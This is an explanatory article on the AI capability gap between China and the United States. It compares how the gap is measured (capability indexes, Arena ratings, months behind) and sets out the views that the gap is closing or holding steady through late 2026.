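# Will China Match the United States in AI Capability by 2027? Forecasts, Evidence and Indicators

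## What the gap is and how it is measured

The capability gap between China and the United States is the difference in capability between the best general-purpose AI models built by developers in each country. These are large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text, and increasingly from images and video, to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The most capable models at any given date are called frontier models. American developers have held the lead since 2023. Whether Chinese developers will catch up by the end of 2027 is in dispute, partly because people define the gap differently. Some measure it in points on a test and others in the number of months Chinese models trail American ones, so people can agree on every test score and still disagree on whether the gap is growing.

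### The developers and their models

Three American companies matter most here: OpenAI, which makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. China has more contenders. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek makes models of the same name, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) makes the GLM series, and the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba makes Qwen. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the Doubao assistant and makes video models. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reported the latest of these video models in July. MiniMax, a smaller firm, has recently joined the group with its own large models.

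Most of the Chinese companies give their models away. A model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and outsiders use it through an app or a paid programming interface (API). Chinese sources usually call downloadable models "open source", and People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that the phrase mainly means open weights.

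The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks models' scores, found that the gap between the two countries closely resembles the gap between closed and open-weight models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American models are closed. The match is not exact, because some American companies also publish weights. OpenAI did so for gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, and Meta and Google have too, though all for models some way below the American best. In early December 2026, Amazon's Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models on a leaderboard for agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), according to *MiniMax M4上线* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

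Alibaba is the main exception on the Chinese side. It launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). Epoch AI lists two earlier Qwen flagships, Qwen2.5-Max (January 2025) and Qwen3-Max (September 2025), as available only through an API, although Stan presents the Qwen4-Max launch as a break with earlier flagships. Alibaba seems to go back and forth on releasing weights. In July 2026 it promised to release those of Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

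Tracking only open-weight models dates Chinese progress a little later than tracking all Chinese models, and misses Qwen4-Max altogether. The delay arises because weights can follow paid access. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, so one of the strongest Chinese models was closed for up to twelve days.

### From GPT-4 to December 2026

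Epoch AI compares models across years using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that it estimates from results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the first Chinese model to pass it on the ECI came fourteen months later, in May 2024. That was the longest lag on record; the average from 2023 to December 2025 was seven months.

The contest drew wide public attention on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length in writing before it answers. The release set off what *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026) calls a "market-shaking panic". R1 had an ECI score of 139.3, and OpenAI's o3-mini, released eleven days later, scored 141.0. By the end of the year, the gap between the leading US and Chinese models was wider. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's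 GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, while the best models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek all scored within a point of 145.

Releases came faster in 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark, according to Shen's *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. The monthly review by the state news agency's Chinese site, 新华网's *模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), includes Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, and Qwen4-Max, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, all released in November.

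At the start of December 2026, the leading American models are GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5 family, and Google's Gemini 4. The leading Chinese models are Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.4. MiniMax launched M4 on 4 December, and the only test results so far are the company's own. DeepSeek is between flagship models. It announced that the smaller V4.1-Flash would take over all requests for V4-Pro until V4.1-Pro launches (DeepSeek, 2026).

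### Points, months behind and months to go

The simplest way to state the gap is as a difference in score. If the leading American model scores 160 on some scale and the leading Chinese model scores 154, the gap is six points. That figure means little by itself, because the size of a point depends on who built the scale and how.

Most analysts measure the gap in time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes two ways of doing this. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader first had the follower's current capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. People who say that China is "seven months behind" nearly always mean the backward-looking gap, which they can calculate from past releases. The forward-looking gap is a forecast that depends on assumptions about computing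 power, talent and how much AI itself speeds up research.

Both can be written in terms of the gap in points and a speed. Let G be the gap in points, v the average speed (in points per month) at which the leader covered that stretch of the scale, and w the speed at which the follower will cover it. Then

backward-looking gap = G / v

forward-looking gap = G / w

The two are equal only if the follower repeats the leader's pace.

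The gap can grow in points while staying the same in months. Suppose a leader starts at 100 and gains one point a month in the first year, two a month in the second and three a month in the third. A follower takes the same path six months later.

| End of month | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112 | 106 | 6 | 6 months |
| 24 | 136 | 124 | 12 | 6 months |
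| 36 | 172 | 154 | 18 | 6 months |

The gap in points has tripled, although the follower is no further behind in time. Conversely, a follower who stayed six points back throughout would be six months behind at the end of the first year and only two months behind at the end of the third. So a headline that China is falling further behind and one that it is keeping pace may both be fair accounts of the same data.

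Now suppose the follower runs short of chips at month 36 and gains only 1.5 points a month from then on. Its backward-looking gap that day is still six months. But it will need twelve months to cover the 18 points, so its forward-looking gap has already doubled, and no one could tell this from the test scores up to that date.

Real data are messier because scores rise in jumps as models are released, and a new Chinese model almost never has exactly the same score as an older American one. An analyst can compare it with the nearest American model below it, which gives a longer lag, or the nearest one above it, which gives a shorter lag, or can fit smooth trend lines through each country's best models and measure the distance between them. In July 2026, scaling01 applied all three methods to Kimi K3, using a preliminary ECI score of about 155.5. The neighbouring American models gave a backward-looking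 gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months, and the trend lines gave 6.1 months. For the forward-looking gap, the trend line projected that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview on 7 March 2027. That is eleven months after Mythos Preview's launch, but less than eight months after Kimi K3's announcement on 16 July. All of these figures are defensible, but they describe one model in one month, so the differences between them do not show a trend.

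For each date, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the days since the leading American model was last no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. While the Chinese leader is behind, the gap grows by one day every day, then drops when a Chinese developer releases a stronger model. A measurement taken just after a big Chinese release will therefore show the gap near its lowest, which is one reason to look for a lasting fall before concluding that the two countries are converging.

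These calculations also date each model from its public release, though a developer may have the model for some time before that. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, as scaling01 notes. If Chinese developers release their models sooner after training than US developers do, the true lag is longer than the gap between release dates.

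### Putting many tests on one scale

All of this assumes that each model has a single score, but individual tests rank models differently. In Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max gets 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it gets 48.5 against 59.6 for Opus 5.5, as Stan reported. A plain average would not resolve this, because tests differ in difficulty, developers do not all report the same ones, and a test that every model passes cannot show which is best.

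Item response theory deals with these problems. Psychologists developed it for school and aptitude exams, where it estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together. In the version behind the ECI, each model has one number, its capability C, and each benchmark has two, a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

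expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar strength. With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and one twenty points above about 88%. With a slope of 0.3, a model ten points above should score about 95%.

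The curve shows why raw percentages can mislead. If two models are ten points apart, and a benchmark with slope 0.1 has a difficulty 30 points below the stronger model and 20 points below the weaker one, they score about 95% and 88%, which looks like near-parity. On a benchmark 25 points harder with the same slope, the same two models score about 62% and 38%. Much of the argument over whether Chinese models have "caught up" on some test depends on how difficult that test is relative to the models' abilities.

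The method estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that bring the predicted scores closest to all the observed ones. Models need not have taken the same tests, as long as their tests overlap enough to link them. scaling01 gives an example from a version of the index that Anthropic computes for itself. GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, has an estimated difficulty slightly below 130. The older model Claude 3 Opus has a capability close to that, so its predicted score is just under 50%. It actually scored 50.4%.

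The zero point and unit of such a scale are conventions. For example, adding ten to every capability and difficulty score changes no prediction. Epoch AI fixes the ECI scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Those models came out in June 2024 and August 2025, so twenty points correspond to a little under fourteen months of American progress in that period, or roughly 1.5 points a month.

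Other indexes have a ceiling, such as the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which runs from 0 to 100. A scale like that compresses differences near its ends. When scaling01 converted Intelligence Index scores into ECI scores, first applying the inverse of the logistic function to undo this compression cut the average error by 37%.

The method's weak point is its assumption that a single number can describe a model's capability. A model that is very good at programming and bad at mathematics gets a middling score that reflects neither skill. If Chinese and American models differ in which skills they are good at, as well as in overall strength, the ECI will show only the overall difference.

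Elo scores, which come from chess, do without tests. They use the results of contests between pairs. If model A has rating R and model B has rating S, then

probability that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R − S) / 400))

A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of ten to one, or a win about 91% of the time, and a lead of 800 points means odds of a hundred to one. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger side only 64% of the wins, and a lead of 20 points gives it 53%. The formula is the same logistic curve as before, with an opponent in place of the benchmark, but Elo points and ECI points are unrelated units. The best-known ratings of this sort for AI come from Arena, a platform where people see two models' answers side by side and vote for the better one. A "win" on Arena is therefore a voter's preference, which may depend as much on style or layout as on capability.

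### What "negligible" could mean

Convergence means that the gap falls to a negligible size and stays there. The gap could count as negligible when tests can no longer distinguish the two leaders. Epoch AI's tolerance of one point equals about three weeks of progress at the 2024–25 pace, but the uncertainty around a single score is much wider. In the data to December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 144.6 with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2, and Qwen3-Max scores 145.3 with an interval from 139.8 to 153.2, which includes GPT-5's score. By this standard, a lag of several months may count as negligible merely because the estimate for one model is imprecise. That seems a good reason not to rely on statistical ties alone.

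A gap could also be real and measurable but too short to matter in practice, depending on how fast the frontier moves and whom the gap affects. scaling01 estimates that AI "time horizons" in software double about every four months. A time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. At that rate of doubling, a follower one month behind can manage tasks about 84% as long as the leader's, and a follower seven months behind only about 30% as long. A company choosing a coding assistant may accept even the larger lag if the model is cheap enough. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token (the unit of text that developers bill for) as Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But even one month might be a very long time for somebody defending a computer network against a new kind of automated attack.

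In the strictest sense, China matches the United States when the best Chinese model equals or beats the best American one. Willison reported on 23 October 2026 that Artificial Analysis had given Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, against 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. On that index, Moonshot had passed the listed models from OpenAI and Google and one of Anthropic's two, but China had not matched the United States because Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so even Moonshot's partial lead needs measuring again. This definition also requires deciding how long a tie must last before it counts.

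The choice among these meanings matters for policy. The United States and its allies restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips, and the case for these export controls rests largely on the belief that they preserve an American lead. That case is weaker if the gap closes anyway, although defenders can answer that it would have closed sooner without the controls. The case is stronger if the gap widens while chips stay scarce in China. The lead also bears on proposals to slow AI development for safety, because it gives American developers time for testing and precautions without being overtaken. A country seven months ahead could pause for two months and stay in front, but a country three weeks ahead would lose first place, and a slowdown would then probably need China's agreement. The relevant measure for such proposals is the forward-looking gap, the time that a leader who stopped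 would stay in front, which cannot be read directly from past scores.

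## The view that the gap is closing

Those who believe China is catching up argue that following costs less than leading, that Chinese developers get more out of each chip, and that so many Chinese companies now build strong models that the failure of one would hardly matter. They point to test results from 2026 in which the American lead is down to a few per cent or a few weeks, but they disagree about how much of the lead remains.

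### Why a follower might catch up

A developer that is behind can start from ideas that frontier developers have already shown to work, without repeating their failed attempts. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, makes a version of this argument in the newsletter Interconnects. He writes that American labs put much of their effort into big steps forward, while Chinese labs concentrate on catching up, which costs less. Much of the knowledge is also public. For example, Gated Delta Networks, a model design that draws heavily on academic research, appeared in late 2024. By mid-2026, Moonshot and Alibaba were using related designs in their latest models, and Nvidia was using a similar hybrid design.

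This explains why a follower can stay close, but it explains less clearly how a follower could take the lead, since a lab that has caught up has no one left to copy. Lambert answers with an analogy to distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's outputs and sometimes ends up better than the teacher.

On this view, efficiency makes up for the chips that export controls keep out of China. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3's new architecture, data and training methods gave it about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of its predecessor, K2. If that figure is right, K3 needs about 40% of the computing power K2 would need to reach the same level of capability. Lambert adds that Chinese labs have raised orders of magnitude less money than their American rivals, and that until recently they had few users to serve, so they could use more of their chips for training. TNW's *China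 narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence as saying that American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms take a leaner approach that may sacrifice some performance. But efficiency closes the gap only if Chinese labs improve it faster than American labs do, and American researchers can also learn from the papers Moonshot publishes.

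A newer argument is that China has more companies building competitive models than the United States does. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google really compete at the American frontier. Dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan, so there is "no single point of failure". Meituan released LongCat-2.0 in June 2026. Alibaba followed around the start of August with Qwen3.8-Max, which "appeared to match or exceed" Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to a Bloomberg article in Business Standard (2026). Together with the summer's releases from Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, that makes five strong models from five companies in about four months.

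A country with several leading labs is more likely to have a new model near the frontier in any given quarter. Suppose each lab has a 30% chance of releasing one each quarter. A country with one such lab gets a near-frontier model in 30% of quarters, while a country with five gets at least one in 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of quarters. This assumes that the labs succeed and fail independently, which is only partly true, because a chip shortage would hit most of them at once. LongCat-2.0 is an exception because, according to Gul, Meituan trained it entirely on Chinese chips. Fortune (2026) reported that it performed on a par with OpenAI and Anthropic models from February, about four months earlier.

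### Stanford's comparison of Arena ratings

The best-known statement of this view is in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. It describes the performance gap between the two countries as "effectively closed". The evidence is the voters' ratings on Arena. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. With the Elo formula, the difference of 39 points becomes a win rate:

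1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

So voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. The same calculation for earlier dates shows how much the gap has narrowed. The 2023 ratings are the rounded figures from Fortune's (2026) account of the report.

| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Difference | Expected American win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | over 1,300 (GPT-4) | under 1,000 | over 300 | at least 85% |
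| February 2025 | 1,405 (o1) | 1,400 (DeepSeek-R1) | 5 | 51% |
| March 2026 | 1,503 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1,464 (Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview) | 39 | 56% |

News reports usually give the March gap as 2.7%, which is the American lead of 39 points divided by a rating of 1,464. The win rate is a better guide, because the percentage depends on the zero point of the Elo scale, which is set by convention, as the ECI's is. If 1,000 were subtracted from every rating, the same lead would be 8.4%.

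All of the narrowing in the table happened before March 2025, and the gap was somewhat wider a year later. The ratings are good evidence that China closed most of the 2023 gap, but not that the gap was still closing in 2026. Stanford HAI describes the gap over the past year as fluctuating between near parity and low single digits. It also found that closed models' lead over open-weight models had widened again, from 7 points in August 2024 to 49 in March 2026, and it warns that Arena ratings may partly reflect how well developers have adapted to the platform.

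### Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages

According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported by TNW, the American lead on LiveBench fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after averaging 10 to 15% over the preceding year. LiveBench is a set of questions, puzzles and tasks scored out of 100. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just reached the top of the ranking for agentic coding, and Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea thought Moonshot's arrival showed that Z.ai's success "was not a one-off".

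In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. The figure comes from a note Lea published on 5 October, after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash. Bloomberg reported the note first, followed in Chinese by 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). The figure appears to continue the earlier series, since the analyst and the test are the same and the note repeats the 9% for May. For early 2026, the note gives 15%, the top of the earlier range.

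DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4. The difference of 2.3 points is 2.8% of the higher score, which is evidently where the 3% comes from. The gap looks larger when measured by points lost, because V4.1-Flash lost 18.9, which is 14% more than the Anthropic model's 16.6. V4.1-Flash ranked only sixth, though it is not DeepSeek's flagship, and Chinese models held three of the top fifteen places.

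China Daily quotes two figures for the gap in the same article, Lea's 3% and Stanford's 2.7%, but they come from different series. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 9% gap on LiveBench two months after Stanford's figure, which was based on Arena. Lea also cautioned that such rankings change.

### The launch of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model so far, almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a network with many specialised parts that uses only a few at a time. It has 896 experts and activates 16, according to Moonshot documents quoted by SemiAnalysis, so it costs much less to run than its total size suggests. It works with images as well as text and can take in a million tokens at once.

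K3's price surprised people who expected another very cheap Chinese model. The Decoder reported that Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, far more than for K3's predecessor and about the same as Western mid-range models. Artificial Analysis measured K3's average cost per task at $0.95, about a tenth less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.06) and about a third of the cost of Claude Fable 5 ($2.75).

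K3's most striking result was on Arena's test of front-end coding, which involves building web pages and other things that users see. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on launch day that developers in that test preferred K3 to every leading American model, including Fable 5 and Sol. On Arena's broader text ranking, K3 tied with Sol and finished above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until June.

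In the Arena ranking printed in MUFG's *AI Weekly* (2026) in late July, K3, the best new Chinese model, was only tenth, one place above Sol and behind nine American models. Among those nine was Claude Opus 4.6, which had led Stanford's comparison on the same platform four months earlier. However, Opus 4.6 also ranked well above Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8, which suggests that voters' preferences did not match the models' capability.

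On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and Sol. Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01. Three of the coding results, from handyai, in *Model Drop*, show how close the contest was in programming:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
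|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 84.6 | 88.8 |
| Program Bench | 77.8 | 76.8 | 77.6 |
| DeepSWE | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |

Moonshot's launch post acknowledged that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and Sol overall, as Arkolith's *Kimi K3 Puts Open AI Models on a Cost Test* noted. Artificial Analysis broadly confirmed the company's results but found that K3 hallucinated more often than its predecessor.

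K3 launched 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 37 days after its Fable 5. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 beat Opus 4.8 and lost to Fable 5, so American developers had reached its level between 37 and 49 days earlier. scaling01 calculated this backward-looking gap as 1.2 to 1.6 months. OpenAI had launched Sol only 7 days before K3, but that interval doesn't measure the lag because K3 did not match Sol overall. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, K3's lag is three or four times as long as on the Artificial Analysis index.

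Demand soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and on 19 July the company stopped taking new subscribers to keep the service running for existing ones. It released the weights on 27 July as promised, under a licence that requires some commercial users to sign a separate agreement. Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's price.

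### Fedasiuk's argument

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, responded to the launch with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, and that the gap had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes these passages, drawing on a South China Morning Post report.

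The older estimate was reasonable. In April the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead*. "Weeks" also fairly describes the gap of 37 to 49 days on the Artificial Analysis index, but not the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A joint American and British assessment later put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). So the argument depends heavily on which tests one trusts.

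Even tests less favourable to China can show it catching up. Duncan reported in the Washington Post, in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test*, that British government researchers found a Chinese model released in June to be about as good at hacking as American models from four to seven months earlier. The year before, they had found a lag of six to ten months. The gap had narrowed by two or three months but was still much longer than a few weeks.

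Fedasiuk told Duncan that if Chinese models kept improving in this way, "the race will really be about deploying frontier capability not building it". If developers in both countries can build equally good models, the advantage goes to whoever can run them for more people and persuade more of the world to depend on them. Low prices and open weights help China attract users. But running models for millions of people takes chips and data centres, where the United States appears to have a decisive advantage, and Moonshot had to turn customers away within three days. The United States could therefore stay ahead in deployment even if Fedasiuk is right about the models.

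K3 also changed the argument about distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution testified in April that the top Chinese models lagged "by several months or more". After the launch, Chan wrote that K3 "puts to rest" the idea that Chinese models are good only because their developers distil American ones. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, agreed that distillation could not explain K3's performance.

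### What its holders concede and expect

Few people who hold this view think that China is already ahead. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Moonshot is Chinese But Its AI Models Are From Another Planet* states that "China has caught up to the US" but adds that Anthropic and OpenAI remain slightly ahead. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 models trailed the leaders by three to six months, according to crypto.news. Lambert thinks K3 cut the gap from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. He considers it plausible that China will lead outright in the near future, but expects American companies to keep making the best models.

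Several Chinese experts are similarly careful. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that the gap was two to three years wide before DeepSeek's breakthrough and had since shrunk to two or three months. The first figure seems too high, since the longest lag on Epoch AI's index is fourteen months. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic capabilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. Yu also complains that developers lose time adapting their models to the different software systems of domestic chips. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, wants more breakthroughs to originate in China, instead of improvements on existing approaches. Tang's concession is awkward for this view, because a country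 that mostly improves on others' ideas may struggle to do more than follow closely.

If the lag stayed at three to five months throughout 2027, the gap would be smaller than it once was but no longer closing. Convergence requires the lag to shrink further and stay smaller after the next American releases. When K3 came out, Axios named GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as the models that might widen the gap again. By late October, OpenAI and Anthropic both had newer models on sale, yet Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was close behind the best of them on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives this view some support.

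Rob Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training centre, told Duncan in July that a Chinese open-weight model would be "on par with Mythos", Anthropic's most capable model of the spring, by the end of 2026. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* proposes a stricter test for 2027, that a Chinese model take and hold first place on a major leaderboard. The two countries' trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index cross in late 2027.

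Gul, by contrast, writes that there may never be a Chinese company that beats the American leaders on every measure, but that different Chinese companies may each lead in one area, as ByteDance has done in video with Seedance. Customers who can pick a model for each job might then quite often find the best one in China, even if an American model still led every overall index. This version of the view is harder to refute, because with enough categories some Chinese model is likely to lead in at least one.

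## The view that China follows at a steady distance

People who hold the steady-distance view think China and the United States improve at about the same rate, with China a few months behind. When a Chinese model nearly matches the best American one, the next American release restores the gap, so in their view a near match is weak evidence of convergence. Claims that China has caught up come and go as new models are released. Zvi Mowshowitz of thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, lists ten occasions between DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 when such claims could revive, including the launches of Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.2.

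Epoch AI's capability scores show several of these cycles. On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3 that came within 2.7 points of the American leader, OpenAI's o3-pro. Thirteen days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which widened the gap to 5.2 points. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking cut it to 4.2 points on 6 November, and twelve days later Google's Gemini 3 Pro widened it to about 7 points. These cycles can occur even if American developers don't time their releases to answer Chinese ones, as long as several of them each release a stronger model every few months.

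### How a lag can stay constant

If following costs less than leading, one might expect the follower to arrive eventually. But the advantage shrinks as the follower gets closer, because less remains to copy. A simple model shows where this leads. Let G again be the gap in points, v the leader's speed and w the follower's, and suppose the follower's speed is proportional to the gap, so that w = kG. When the follower is faster than the leader, the gap shrinks and the follower slows down. When it is slower, the gap grows and the follower speeds up. The gap settles where the two speeds are equal:

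G = v / k

backward-looking gap = G / v = 1 / k

A follower that covers a seventh of the remaining distance each month therefore ends up seven months behind, whatever the leader's speed.

A steady lag in time can still mean a growing difference in what the models can do, because the leader is now improving faster. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on its index between GPT-4 and early 2025, while the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the first rate and about 8 at the second. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. If that still holds, a follower seven months behind used to manage tasks about 60% as long as the leader's and now manages tasks about a third as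 long.

The model leaves out the factors that presumably determine k, which are how many chips Chinese developers have, how good their researchers are and how much they can learn from American models. A large change in any of these would move the lag to a new level. The steady-distance view holds only if these conditions stay much the same or their changes cancel out.

### Epoch AI's seven months

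The best-known estimate of the lag is seven months, the average of the lags that Epoch AI calculates for each day in its data. Epoch AI first lists the models that had their country's highest ECI score on release. It then drops the first model from each country, Meta's LLaMA-65B and China's Baichuan1-7B, because both were probably behind the true frontier.

For example, the lag was eight months on 17 December 2025, the date of the newest model in this dataset. The best Chinese score by then was 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. With the one-point tolerance, an American model had to score more than 146.3 to count as better. The first to do so was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and was released on 16 April, eight months earlier.

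The lag never fell below four months over the whole period. The longest lag, the fourteen months before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, raises the average a lot, to seven months. Someone who quotes "seven months" as China's current distance is therefore partly describing that earlier lag.

A model's score can also change when another model gets a new result, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks jointly. In the version of 1 September 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking has 146.1 points and o3 has 147.1, which puts them just within the one-point tolerance. With these scores, the lag on 17 December 2025 was about six months instead of eight.

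### The same rule applied to newer scores

The September scores extend the calculation by more than eight months. The table lists every Chinese model that set a national record from September 2025 on. The fourth column applies Epoch AI's one-point rule on the day of release. The last column instead uses the date when Epoch AI's straight trend line for the American frontier reached the Chinese model's score.

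| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Lag by the one-point rule (months) | Lag behind the American trend line (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 Sep 2025 | 145.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 Nov 2025 | 146.1 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 Mar 2026 | 149.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
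| GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

By the one-point rule, nine record releases from four Chinese companies were all between 4.4 and 5.7 months behind the United States, a very steady lag. These lags are measured on release days, so the average over all days is longer.

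Some of the steadiness may be luck, because the rule is sensitive to near-ties. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.04 points below o3-pro. With 0.04 points more, it would have counted as equal, and its lag would have been 3.8 months instead of 5.7. With 0.22 points more, Kimi K3 would have tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag would have been 2.8 months instead of 4.4. The trend-line column has no such jumps, and it is less steady. Its lag grew through the winter, peaked in March 2026 and then fell by three months.

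The scores cover models released through 1 September. By that date, no later Chinese model had beaten Kimi K3, and the lag had grown back to 5.9 months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came closest, with 156.4. The leading American model, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, about five points above Kimi K3.

### Open-weight and closed models in 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a related comparison of the best open-weight and the best closed models. From 1 January to 28 May the open-weight models were behind by an average of four months and 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch's earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found a gap of three months. Nearly all the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the comparison is further evidence that China's gap is not shrinking, although the increase is small.

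Epoch AI's estimate of four months is shorter than the five or six that the one-point rule gives for the same period, mainly because Epoch AI defined a tie more generously. It drew random samples from the benchmark results, with replacement, and re-estimated all the ECI scores for each sample. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples, so only a clearly better closed model counted as still ahead. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The one-point rule also gives a lag of about six months for Chinese models over the same five-month period.

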